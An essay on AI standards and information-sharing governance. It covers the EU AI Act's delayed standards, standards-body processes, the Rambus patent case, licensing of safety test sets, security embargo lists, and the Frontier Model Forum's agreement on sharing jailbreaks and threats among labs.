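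The European Union's AI Act has given a harder deadline to JTC 21, a joint AI committee set up in 2021 by CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations. The committee is writing the standards that companies can use to show that their high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or policing, comply with the act. In 2024 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that the committee was running late, partly because members struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, later described heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation, and stressed the scale of the job.

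In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public ballot, it would skip the formal vote that normally follows, and any comments would be held for the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

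The first standard came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it builds and maintains its AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a "significant milestone". After publication, the European Commission reviews each standard against the law before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a listed standard are legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. The Commission listed this one on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

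By then the EU had postponed the act's high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026, through an amending act that entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one of its reasons. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the act will now take full effect in 2028. JTC 21 had a difficult start because the final text of the law only appeared in 2024. Even so, five years passed between the committee's creation and its first standard for the act, and the legislature adjusted its timetable to the committee's.

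Frontier labs now release new models every few months, and sometimes more often. At one release a quarter, a lab would release eight models in the time it took to complete the average IETF standard in Simcoe's data, and twelve during a 36-month ISO project. A standard that named particular test questions would be useless by the time it was published, but one that specified how to report a test, or who inside the company must see the result, could last much longer.

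*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division between the labs' own safety frameworks and international risk management standards. The labs' frameworks named specific dangers and thresholds and were easy to update, but often didn't explain why a threshold was set where it was. The international standards were more rigorous about justifying such choices, but they were abstract and too slow to keep up with frontier AI. The paper calls for future standards to combine the two. Given the timetables above, that would work best if the method went in the slowly revised standard and the thresholds went in a document that can be updated faster.

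### What the faster routes give up

Standards organisations can answer complaints about speed by pointing to the documents they publish through a lighter approval process. ISO committees can issue a technical specification when a subject is still developing, or a publicly available specification (PAS) when the market urgently needs one. The committee's participating members can approve either document in a single eight-week ballot, without the 12-week vote of all national bodies.

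The faster routes also make it harder to block a document. In a committee of 30 countries that all vote, eight negative votes stop a full standard, 11 stop a technical specification, which needs two-thirds in favour, and 15 stop a PAS, which needs only a simple majority. ISO also allows competing specifications on the same subject, which is a problem if the aim is for every lab to report its results in the same way. The committee must convert a PAS into another type of document or withdraw it within six years, which is hardly a drawback for AI. The same limit applies to ISO's international workshop agreements, which come from open workshops instead of committees.

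A committee can also adopt an outside organisation's published document as a PAS, and the committee's chair can start the ballot without a separate vote. For example, the Frontier Model Forum could offer SC 42 its reporting scheme for biological safety tests. The labs would get ISO's name on their text within months, but most of the countries voting on it would not have helped write it.

Lighter documents can also be slow. The IETF papers in Simcoe's control group carried no endorsement and caused little conflict, but still took 595 days on average.

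Foundations can move much faster. The Agentic AI Foundation launched MCP Apps on 26 January 2026, 48 days after the foundation began. But OpenAI and Anthropic built it by combining OpenAI's existing software kit with a community project that already did much the same thing, and it was an optional extension. No national body had to consult its hospitals, unions or small companies about it. That is reasonable for a way to show a dashboard inside a chat window, but it would be harder to defend for a rule about when a model is too dangerous to release.

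## Patents, copyright and licences

A committee can give one member a lasting advantage by writing that member's patented invention into the standard. Everyone who complies must then use the invention, and its owner can charge them for it.

Suppose a patented chip design saves 10 cents a chip over the next best design. While a standards committee is still choosing between them, no manufacturer would pay more than 10 cents a chip for a licence. Once factories and other components depend on the standard, switching designs might cost $2 a chip, so the patent owner can ask for almost $2.10, which is known as hold-up. The extra $2 comes from the standard rather than the quality of the invention.

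### Rambus and the memory standards

The best-known example concerns computer memory. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2008), the founders of Rambus applied for a patent on a faster memory design in April 1990. In February 1992 the company joined JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, which approved the SDRAM standard in 1993. Rambus attended its last JEDEC meeting in December 1995 and resigned in June 1996, writing that its licensing terms "may not be consistent" with those of standards bodies.

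JEDEC gave final approval to its next standard, DDR, in 1999. That year Rambus began telling manufacturers that it held patents on four technologies, two of them used in SDRAM and all four in DDR. About 90% of memory production followed the two standards. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that Rambus had concealed its patent interests from JEDEC and had used what it learned in JEDEC meetings to amend its pending patent applications.

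The FTC brought a complaint against Rambus in 2002. An administrative judge dismissed it, but the commissioners overruled the judge in 2006. They then capped Rambus's royalties at 0.25% for SDRAM and 0.5% for DDR for three years, and barred it from charging any royalties after that.

The appeals court overturned the FTC's decision in 2008. The FTC had found that if Rambus had been honest, JEDEC would either have chosen other technologies or have made Rambus promise reasonable licence fees, but it could not say which. The court assumed that Rambus's deception harmed competition if it kept JEDEC from choosing other technologies. In the second case, Rambus would have had the same monopoly but charged less for it. Under US law, a lawful monopolist does not break the rule against monopolisation merely by lying to get a higher price. Because the FTC had not ruled out the second possibility, it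 had not proved its case. This makes sense as antitrust law, but a deceived committee must then prove what it would have chosen years earlier.

The judges also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. The written policy covered patents and pending applications, and didn't mention amendments that a member was still drafting. The court said a rule that makes competitors reveal their secrets should define "what, when, how, and to whom" they must disclose. Labs that agree to share incident data would need equally precise rules, or a member that withheld data could say it had never promised to share it.

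The Supreme Court refused to hear the FTC's appeal on 23 February 2009, as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Denies FTC Request to Review Rambus Inc. v. FTC* (2009) reported, and the FTC dropped its complaint that May. By contrast, the European Commission's *Case COMP/38.636* (2009) made binding Rambus's five-year offer to charge no royalties for SDRAM and DDR chips and at most 1.5% for later generations. Rambus's existing DDR contracts set a rate of 3.5%. The Commission did not formally find that Rambus had broken the law, but it said that a company could abuse its position this way without breaching a standards body's precise rules.

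Private lawsuits lasted until 2013. That June, SK Hynix settled with a five-year licence worth $240 million (McAfee 2013, *Rambus, Hynix Ink $240M Deal Ending Patent Saga*). Micron was then the last holdout among the memory makers (AnandTech, *Rambus and Micron Bury the Hatchet*). In December it agreed to pay up to $280 million over seven years, ending 13 years of litigation (Bishop 2013, *Rambus, Micron End 13-Year Feud With $280M Licensing Deal*). *Rambus Ruling Overturned*, a commentary whose author filed four briefs in the litigation, warned that a Rambus win could make other companies wonder whether it is "safer and smarter to cheat".

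### Two ways to prevent an ambush

Most formal standards bodies combine a duty to disclose patents with a promise to license essential ones on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, usually called RAND in the United States. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, expects members to make reasonable efforts to report essential patents promptly, then asks their owners to promise FRAND terms. ISO and the IEC let a patent holder offer free licences, offer reasonable paid ones, or refuse. If the holder refuses, the standard must not depend on the patent.

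A FRAND promise is not itself a licence. Rudin (2026) explains in *Coffee & Standards* that the patent owner and each user still have to negotiate the price, and that most of the litigation is about what counts as reasonable. The promise also covers only "necessary claims", the parts of a patent that nobody can avoid when following the standard. Brooks and Geradin stress in *Interpreting and Enforcing the Voluntary FRAND Commitment* that the promise is a private contract with the standards body, although people often debate it as if it were public law.

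W3C instead requires anyone who joins a working group to license essential patents free of charge to everyone in the world, members or not, for the life of the patents. A participant that wants to keep charging for a patent has 150 days after the first public draft to identify and exclude it, and a further 60 days if a later draft adds something new. W3C also requires members to disclose unpublished patent applications whose claims they developed from a working group's information. The FTC said Rambus had secretly developed claims in this way.

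W3C's rules would probably have prevented only half of Rambus's patent ambush at JEDEC. Rambus was still a member when JEDEC finished the SDRAM standard, so it would have had to license the two disputed technologies in that standard for free or openly exclude them. But a member that leaves W3C is bound only by what is already in the drafts. When Rambus left JEDEC, the two technologies that DDR added had appeared in a member survey but not in a draft standard.

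Free licensing suits software better than FRAND does. CSIAC's *Implementing Open Standards in Open Source* calls RAND promises "of little use" to open-source developers, who can't easily collect royalties from users they don't know. Telecoms companies, which expect to earn money from their large patent portfolios, tend to prefer FRAND. Some bodies let each committee choose its terms. OASIS's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy FAQ* lists four options, including a promise not to enforce patents.

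### The Joint Development Foundation's menu

The Joint Development Foundation, which hosts Appia, gives each project a tick-box form with terms that nobody may negotiate, so projects can start in days. Rudin says companies used to spend three to nine months negotiating agreements that all ended up much the same. According to its own history, the foundation grew out of Rudin's work as a lawyer at Microsoft and launched in 2015, so Rudin is not a neutral judge of it. Each project is legally separate, so joining one does not expose a company's patents to another.

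One of its forms is the Trust over IP Foundation's *Working Group Charter*, a template from a digital identity project:

| Subject | Options | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in documents | Grant to the project; Creative Commons Attribution 4.0; Open Web Foundation 1.0 | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |
| Patents | Royalty-free RAND; "International"; Open Web Foundation 1.0; W3C terms; no patent licence | W3C terms |
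| Source code | Apache 2.0; MIT; Mozilla 2.0; other; no code | Apache 2.0 |

All three defaults let anyone use the work for free, for any purpose. The patent options are also open. Under the royalty-free RAND option, each participant must offer a free licence "to all applicants" (quoted in McCown, 2024, *Participation Licenses*). A group could write a restrictive licence into the "other" box for code, but the form has no such box for documents.

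Open-source projects also need permission from everyone whose work they include. The template uses the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. Other projects ask for a contributor licence agreement, which grants rights explicitly. W3C's version for its community groups gives a perpetual, worldwide licence to copy, adapt, sublicense and distribute the contribution.

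Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence. Recipients can use, change and sell the work under very few conditions, mainly that they keep the legal notices and mark the files they change. Each contributor also licenses its patents, but only those that cover its own contribution. In the chapter *Patent Policy in Practice*, Rudin argues that this makes Apache a poor licence for a specification. Google released its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets AI agents from different companies exchange messages, under Apache terms. A developer who reads the document and builds an independent version gets almost no patent protection from those terms. Rudin works for a competitor of Google, but the legal point applies to anyone's specification. The title of Westlaw Today's *Agent Interoperability Protocols as the Next Standard Essential Patent Frontier* (2026) suggests that patent lawyers are aware of the patent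 issues around these protocols.

### Why these rules fit safety material badly

All of these rules assume that the committee wants to publish its work and that the danger is someone charging for it. With an evaluation set, a collection of jailbreaks or an elicitation method (a technique for drawing out a model's full ability), the danger is usually that the wrong person will read it. Patents don't help, because a patent publicly explains how the invention works. Copyright protects the wording of a test question but not the facts in its answer, so someone who learns a laboratory technique from the answer can use it without copying the text.

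Trade secret law is a closer match. Jorda's *Trade Secret Licensing* defines a trade secret as commercially valuable information that its owner keeps secret. But in *The Intellectual Property Landscape of Standards*, Rudin calls trade secrets and standards "fundamentally incompatible". Rudin argues that once a company explains an invention to dozens of competitors, secrecy is effectively gone, even if they have all signed confidentiality agreements. Six labs sending files to named people could keep secrets better than dozens of companies in a meeting room, but they would still be relying on their confidentiality agreement, since an ordinary patent policy would not protect them.

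Labs could also repeat what Rambus did. If one lab describes a new defence against jailbreaks, another could quietly amend a pending patent application to cover it and later demand royalties for its use. W3C's disclosure rule would require the second lab to disclose the application. A safety exchange could go further and forbid members to patent what they learn from each other.

Labs will mostly want a field-of-use restriction, a term that allows some purposes and forbids others, such as the Frontier Model Forum's list of covered uses. Such terms are incompatible with open source. The Open Source Definition, the standard test of whether a licence qualifies, bars restrictions on fields of endeavour, including genetic research. Lawyers disagree about other parts of the definition, such as whether it leaves room for patent royalties on open-source code. Kappos and Harrington think it does, and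 *OSS and FRAND* (2019) argues against them. Even if they are right that a licence may charge for use, the definition plainly bars it from forbidding particular uses.

Standards bodies' patent rules allow a little more. W3C lets a patent owner limit its licence to products that implement the specification, and to what the specification requires. It allows no further restrictions on use of the technology, so an owner could not add "for safety testing only". A typical FRAND clause, such as the one in Law Insider's *RAND Mode Clause Samples*, covers implementations of the final specification and requires the owner to offer a licence to all applicants. A lab might argue that a safety condition is reasonable if it applies to everyone equally. It would find it much harder to defend refusing a licence to a particular Chinese developer.

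Standards bodies have more freedom with copyright. According to Rudin, ISO changed its terms in 2023 to prohibit people from using its standards as AI training data. Rudin thinks ISO is concerned about lost sales. A similar term could keep test questions out of training sets, but ISO sells its standards to anyone who pays.

### One test set on three sets of terms

Suppose a lab writes 300 questions and answers about working with dangerous viruses and contributes them to a shared project. It could release them under Apache 2.0, submit them to a body with a FRAND policy, or share them under a contract. The contract allows recipients to run the test on their own models and use the results to improve safeguards, but not to train a model on the questions or pass them on. The table shows what three recipients could do, leaving aside laws on weapons and exports, which would apply in every case.

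| Recipient | Apache 2.0 | FRAND policy | Restrictive contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | May run the test, train on it, adapt it, sell it or publish it | May demand a licence to any patents needed to run the test; copyright terms decide whether it may copy the questions | May run the test and fix its safeguards; may not train on the questions or share them |
| Independent evaluator | The same | The same | The same, if it signs; otherwise it has no permission |
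| Stranger with a leaked copy | The same | The same | No permission, but has made no promise to the lab |

Under Apache, the rival lab could train a model to be better at virology without breaking the licence. The lab that wrote the questions could not revoke the licence if a question later turned out to be more dangerous than the lab had thought. It could stop distributing the file, but anyone who already had a copy could keep sharing it.

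Every entry in the FRAND column is the same because FRAND is a promise to license patents fairly, and a lab probably has no patent on a list of questions. Without a patent, the promise neither lets anyone copy the test nor stops anyone from learning from it.

When a lab shares safety test questions, only the contract restricts them to safety testing and forbids capability training on them, and it binds only those who sign it. The lab might have a copyright or trade secret claim against someone who never signed, but that person would still know the answers after losing in court. To enforce the contract against a rival that did sign, the lab would first have to find out that the rival had trained on the questions, which is difficult because training happens in private.

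### What transfers well

Reporting formats, evaluation software and taxonomies fit the existing rules much better. They resemble Cihon's network standards and need not contain anything dangerous. For example, a lab can report how it ran a test without revealing the questions. The Linux Foundation says Appia already plans to make testing criteria, evaluation guidelines and "component typologies" publicly available.

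The simplest arrangement for software is to keep the testing program separate from the test questions. Labs could share the code that runs a model, records its answers and calculates a score under Apache 2.0, while each lab loads the sensitive questions from a private file that it holds under contract. Outsiders could then check the scoring method for errors without seeing the questions. The Trust over IP template fits this arrangement because it does not allow a specification to require particular source code. A lab could keep its own testing software and still report results in the common format.

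Companies that use a published method still need a promise that they won't be charged for patents on it. Otherwise, a lab could patent a way of scoring dangerous capabilities, persuade a committee to adopt it, and then charge every company that has to report a score. For the written specification, the W3C patent terms in the Joint Development Foundation's form would guard against this better than the Apache licence, because they cover the essential patents of every working group member, including those that contributed no text.

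## What members may keep secret

Most standards bodies would struggle to offer the confidentiality contracts needed to protect dangerous test questions. Their rules require them to show drafts to outsiders, and a formal standard written in secret could lose the legal status that makes it worth having.

### Openness at the WTO, the IETF and W3C

In November 2000, a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Under trade law, governments should base their technical regulations on international standards, and the six principles help determine which standards count as international. ISO and the IEC wrote their joint procedures to safeguard these principles, according to JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC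 Directives, Part 1*.

For transparency, the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) recommends that a standards body announce a planned standard early, give members the draft on request, allow enough time for written comments, take those comments into account, and publish the standard promptly after adopting it. Interested parties in every WTO member, including China and Russia, should have easy access to the essential information. Under the openness principle, the relevant bodies of all WTO members should also be able to join without discrimination and take part at every stage, from proposing work to voting.

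An ISO committee that followed these principles could not keep a set of virology questions secret. Delegating the sensitive part to a private group wouldn't help, because the principles also apply to work that a standards body delegates. But ISO could write a standard about secret material. The principles favour standards that specify performance rather than design, so a standard could specify how hard a virology test must be, who must check the answers and how a lab must report its score, without publishing the questions.

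The IETF's stricter rules bar people from submitting confidential material as a contribution, and nobody may assume that a contribution will stay confidential. "Contribution" covers nearly everything a participant says in an IETF setting, including remarks at meetings and posts to mailing lists. An engineer who described an unfixed jailbreak to a working group would in effect have published it, even if everyone in the room promised to keep it secret.

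W3C has three levels of access: public, member-only and team-only (W3C's staff). Member organisations' representatives and invited experts can read member-only material, but must keep it confidential, including from the press. A working group's charter can make its proceedings member-only. Member-only access is adequate for an unfinished draft or a record of votes, but it is poor protection for a working attack on a lab's model because W3C has more than 400 members. Far fewer people can see team-only material, but they mostly work for W3C and couldn't fix the model.

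### How the Linux security list works

Open communities keep some matters private. The IETF committee that chooses the organisation's leaders deliberates in confidence, and the Linux kernel developers have a private security team. Secrecy is especially justified when someone finds a software flaw, because announcing it before a fix exists helps attackers more than users.

Linux distributions, which are packaged versions of the operating system such as Debian and Ubuntu, compete for users but ship much of the same code. If one distribution releases a fix before the others, attackers can study it, work out the flaw and attack the other distributions' users. Openwall, a security project, runs two private mailing lists to prevent this, one for Linux distributions and a broader one that includes other Unix-like systems. It publishes the rules in *Operating system distribution security contact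 lists*.

A distribution must meet nine criteria to join. Someone must actively maintain it, and it must have users outside its own organisation. If it only rebuilds another distribution, it needs a convincing reason to think membership would help it release fixes sooner. Every applicant needs a public record, going back at least a year, of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because a distribution that takes months to fix flaws would gain little from a week's notice. Applicants must also take part in public security discussions, accept the list's policy, handle encrypted email and help run the lists.

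The last criterion is that someone must vouch for the applicant, either a member of the private list or an unaffiliated person who has been active for years on the public list, oss-security. The community discusses each application on the public list, so anyone can read the objections. The Frontier Model Forum does not give the public a comparable view of its admissions.

A typical report goes through four steps:

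1. The person who found the flaw considers telling the affected software's developers first. For flaws in the Linux kernel this is compulsory, and the reporter must wait for the kernel security team's repair before writing to the private list.
2. The reporter emails the list, preferably with encryption, and proposes a date for making the flaw public. The server encrypts the message again for each subscriber. All subscribers are named individuals, since Openwall does not accept group addresses.
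3. Members prepare their repairs. They may tell only those colleagues who need to know, and only after those colleagues accept the same terms.
4. On the agreed date, the reporter describes the flaw on the public list in enough detail for non-members to repair it too. The reporter may hold back working attack code, though Openwall encourages people to post it within the next 30 days.

The period of secrecy, or embargo, can last at most 14 days. Openwall prefers less than seven and asks reporters not to request an extension. Even the private discussion may become public afterwards, which surprises some people. Solar Designer, Openwall's founder, suggested on the oss-sec mailing list that they mistakenly think the private list stays private permanently.

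Members may use what they learn to repair the flaw for their own users. In rare, extreme cases they may also protect the infrastructure most essential to those users' security, provided the changes reveal as little as possible. Until the embargo ends, they may not hint at the flaw in public or include an unexplained repair in an update.

If a member leaks something, it must tell the reporter and the list as soon as it finds out. It must then investigate, report exactly how far the information spread, and explain how it will prevent another leak. Openwall controls who stays on the list, and people who vouched for a careless distribution would presumably regret it, but the policy names no penalty and depends on members reporting their own leaks.

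The list has a modest form of audit. In a message, Openwall (2017) assigned members to record when each report reached the private list and when it became public, and to publish the average embargo length and the raw data, except for flaws still under embargo. Members had tried to do this before, but it was "everyone's and no one's responsibility".

This audit works because the flaws eventually become public, and anyone can then check how long members kept them secret. Labs could copy the arrangement for jailbreaks, although a 14-day embargo may be too short if the repair involves retraining a model, and a slightly altered prompt may still work afterwards. A test question about growing a dangerous virus never becomes safe to publish. An embargo list is therefore a reasonable model for sharing vulnerabilities but a bad one for sharing test questions, which someone would have to guard indefinitely.

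### Traffic lights and information sharing centres

Security teams in other industries exchange warnings that vary widely in sensitivity. Many label them with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels and a stricter version of one. The right-hand column below applies them to a jailbreak that one lab sends to another.

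| Label | Who may see the information | Effect on a shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at a meeting | The recipient can't pass it to the colleague who would repair the model |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The safety team can work on a repair |
| AMBER | The same, plus clients who need to know | The lab can also warn business customers |
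| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Security teams at many other companies may see it |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The lab can post it online |

The sender can add further restrictions on sharing, and a recipient who wants to share more widely must get explicit permission. The defaults could allow wider sharing than an AI lab expects. "Amber" permits sharing with clients, and a large lab has many. "Green" permits sharing with the community, which means the whole cybersecurity and defence community unless the sender defines it differently. The Linux lists treat their reports as amber but forbid members to tell clients, or even the rest of their own organisation.

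The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) controls who receives information but not what they do with it. A lab could train its next commercial model on a collection of jailbreaks labeled amber without violating the label's terms. The label also has no legal force, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) notes.

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) make the labels more binding. Companies in one industry use an ISAC to exchange warnings about attacks, and they accept its rules when they join. Under the *Operating Rules* of FS-ISAC, which covers the financial sector, all information carries a TLP classification, and nobody may share amber or red information outside the membership. Vendors have to sign an agreement that incorporates the rules. A bank that passed on an amber report could therefore be breaking rules it agreed to follow.

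People often forget to label submissions, so Health-ISAC's *Code of Conduct* treats anything unlabelled as amber. It also lets the centre reuse members' information in anonymous or aggregated form, which is one way to learn from incidents without exposing the company involved.

Anonymity would protect frontier labs less, because a frank report would more or less identify its sender. In a group of six, each recipient would have only five possible senders to consider, and the transcript of a jailbreak will often reveal which model produced it.

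Some ISACs also limit how members use the information they receive. *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026), from the Australian centre CI-ISAC, forbids members to take "any competitive advantage" against each other from anything they obtain through it. The rule is simple and attractive, but frontier labs would have trouble applying it literally, since a safer model is often a better product too. They need a rule that lets a lab use a warning to make its own model safer, even if it gains a competitive advantage, but forbids it to use the warning to work out a rival's research plans.

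A company may also hesitate to describe its failures to a regulator that can punish it. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum for central banks and financial regulators, with its own portal and confidential, sometimes anonymous, sharing. Subscribing to the forum does not make a regulator a member of FS-ISAC. Labs could set up a similar forum for government AI institutes, so that officials receive selected warnings without reading everything the companies tell each other.

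### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to set up information sharing since it launched in July 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on what to share and how to protect the companies legally. It also tested the idea on material that members were publishing anyway, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI reported on malicious users.

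All the member companies then signed an agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025, a date given in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In May 2026 the participants were still the Forum's six members. The agreement covers three categories of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
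- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share details of suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattack, and models acting autonomously.

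Dangerous-capability evaluations fit most naturally into the third category. Incident data could fit any of the three, depending on what went wrong, but some incidents would probably fit none, such as a chatbot giving one user terrible medical advice without being jailbroken.

Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum summarised in its May 2026 brief:

| Covered use | What the recipient may do |
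|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems that detect threats, and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust how it develops models for safety, for instance by generating training data to close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including automated tests and simulated attacks |
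| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot anomalies, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

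Most of the published descriptions of these uses end with a restriction, such as "for safety and security purposes only". The description of safety research does not, and safety research is also the hardest category to define. A technique for keeping a model on task over several days could count as safety research because it makes the model more predictable, but it could also help a lab sell more agents. The full agreement may define safety research more tightly, but a lab that wanted to stretch the rules would probably start with this category.

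The restrictions also depend on purpose, which is hard to observe. Suppose Lab A sends Lab B 500 prompts that trick models into explaining cyberattacks. Lab B trains its model to refuse such harmful requests and answer similar but harmless ones. The new model refuses more attackers and fewer legitimate security engineers, who then buy more of it. Lab B has stayed within the covered uses and also gained commercially. If it had instead used the prompts to find out what Lab A's model could do and copied the best parts, the files on its servers might look much the same.

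The Frontier Model Forum says the sharing has improved safety at its member companies. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared information in all three categories, from jailbreaks to improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer prompts in biology and cybersecurity that could help either a researcher or an attacker.

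These statements are encouraging, but they come from the organisation that runs the programme. The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, any sanctions for breaking it, or how much members have shared, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone enforces the use limits. Industry groups range from publicity exercises to bodies with real power over their members, and outsiders can't place the Forum in that range from a signed agreement alone.

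The Forum describes the agreement as voluntary and says it "enables" the signatories to share. Members therefore probably have no duty to share, and a lab that contributed nothing would not be in breach, though one that misused or leaked a rival's information presumably would be. A sanctions clause might protect the secrets well but do nothing about labs that benefit from the agreement without contributing.

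The Forum has a reasonable case for keeping the agreement narrow. In the May brief, it argues that well-defined categories bring together the teams working on a problem and give them information they can act on. Under a vague mandate, members may overwhelm each other with trivia, or an important warning may be missed because nobody knows who should receive it. Meserole made a similar point to Congress, asking for "signal rather than volume". Lawyers are also more likely to approve a short list of topics than a promise to share anything relevant to safety.

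This is a good argument against judging the Forum by how many files its members exchange, but it doesn't explain the lack of other measures. The Forum could publish the median time between one lab discovering a serious jailbreak and the other five receiving it, or how many of the six labs contributed in a given year. Neither figure would help an attacker. The volunteers who run the Linux lists set out to publish similar figures with far less money.

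### Sharing information about copycats

The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three labs had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that violated their terms of service. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

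The US government soon backed the idea. In a memo on 23 April, the White House promised to promote wider information sharing among American developers and help them detect unauthorised extraction of their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

The safety argument, which Meserole made to Congress, is that a copied model has the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole added that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, which would then help state-linked hackers, and said that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" unless the US also dealt with distillation. That claim is too strong, because the same testimony describes attackers who already use frontier models, and stopping the copying would leave much of that problem in place. But a capable model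 with no safeguards is dangerous, and labs can see attempts that governments can't see to build one.

The commercial argument is that a company that distils a rival's model skips much of the research cost and can then undercut the rival's prices. Labs with closed models also stand to benefit if powerful open-weight models receive more scrutiny, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed in describing the two companies' warnings to policymakers about those models. Critics of that scrutiny include David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration.

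Whether distillation falls within the Forum's agreement is debatable. The "threats" category covers unauthorised access to models, which arguably includes opening thousands of accounts under false names to harvest answers. One of the nine covered uses is improving systems that detect unauthorised access, but only for "safety and security purposes", so a lab would be allowed to block an account to prevent misuse but not to protect revenue. The Forum's original announcement described the sharing as a way to manage risks to national security and public safety. Its May brief, published five weeks after the Bloomberg report, does not mention distillation.

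If a company copied a lab's model, added excellent safeguards and sold it at a tenth of the price, most of the danger would be gone, but the labs would surely still want to stop it because all of the commercial harm would remain. They would also want to stop a company that gave its copy away with no safeguards, and a government should want the same. Blocking suspicious accounts works equally well against both companies, so the labs' information sharing is both safety cooperation and commercial protection, in proportions that nobody outside the labs can measure.

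A commercial motive affects what others can learn from the sharing, though it doesn't make the sharing illegitimate. In the earlier simple model of exchange, each lab loses *c* when it gives away a record, which tempts every lab to withhold. A lab loses very little by warning others about a copier, and may even benefit, because a copier that every lab blocks is a weaker competitor. So *c* is around zero or negative, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. The April sharing suggests that the Forum's channel can carry urgent information between fierce rivals, but it is weak evidence that a lab would use the channel to admit that its own safeguards had failed.

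The sharing could also harm innocent customers. A team that tests a model for dangerous capabilities may send it thousands of similar, odd-looking questions, roughly as a distiller does. If three labs exchange lists of suspicious accounts, an independent evaluator could lose access to all three because of one mistaken entry. The Forum's public documents do not describe a way to appeal. A shared blocklist might also create antitrust trouble, since competitors would be acting together against particular customers.

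### What would make secrecy credible

Labs will share their most sensitive material only if they believe recipients will handle it as promised. To give labs that confidence, a host needs to vet recipients, limit how they use the material, audit their compliance and penalize breaches.

The Forum's admission criteria vet companies, but individuals receive the sensitive files. Openwall's practice of subscribing named individuals, each with someone to vouch for them, would suit the labs well. Researchers often move between AI companies, so the host would need to remove access on the day someone resigns. It could also keep recipients off commercial training teams for a few months after they see a rival's material. Some labs would resist this because their best safety researchers also work on products.

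Use limits are easier to check when they describe actions instead of intentions. To enforce "for safety purposes only", an auditor would have to know why a lab used the files. With a rule such as "No lab may put these files into a training run, except to teach a model to refuse them", the auditor can check the lab's training records, if the lab has kept them.

Permanent secrets are harder to audit than embargoed ones because the public never sees the material. The host could log every file access and give each lab a slightly different copy so that leaks can be traced. Neither measure would catch a lab that quietly trained on what it received. Detecting that would require giving someone outside the membership access to the labs' records, which the labs may find harder to accept than trusting each other.

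A penalty must be large to deter misuse that is unlikely to be detected. Suppose misusing a rival's files would earn a lab $10 million, and an auditor would catch it one time in 20. The penalty must exceed $200 million for misuse to lose money on average. Expulsion from the exchange might cost that much to a lab that relies on the others' warnings, but almost nothing to a lab that is far ahead.

Expulsion would also hurt the labs that did nothing wrong. They would lose the offender's warnings and might not hear about new jailbreaks circulating on its models. A better penalty might be a temporary suspension, during which the offender receives only urgent warnings but must keep sending its own, plus a payment fixed in the contract. The board would have difficulty imposing either because the accused lab holds one of its six seats, so the labs would benefit from agreeing on the payment and choosing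 an outside arbitrator before any of them is under suspicion.

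## What antitrust law allows

If six labs sign a contract precise enough for them to trust each other, that contract is also written evidence of an agreement between competitors. Such agreements draw scrutiny under antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, so a lab's lawyers will want to know what members may discuss and promise before anyone sends a file.

### Why rivals need legal cover

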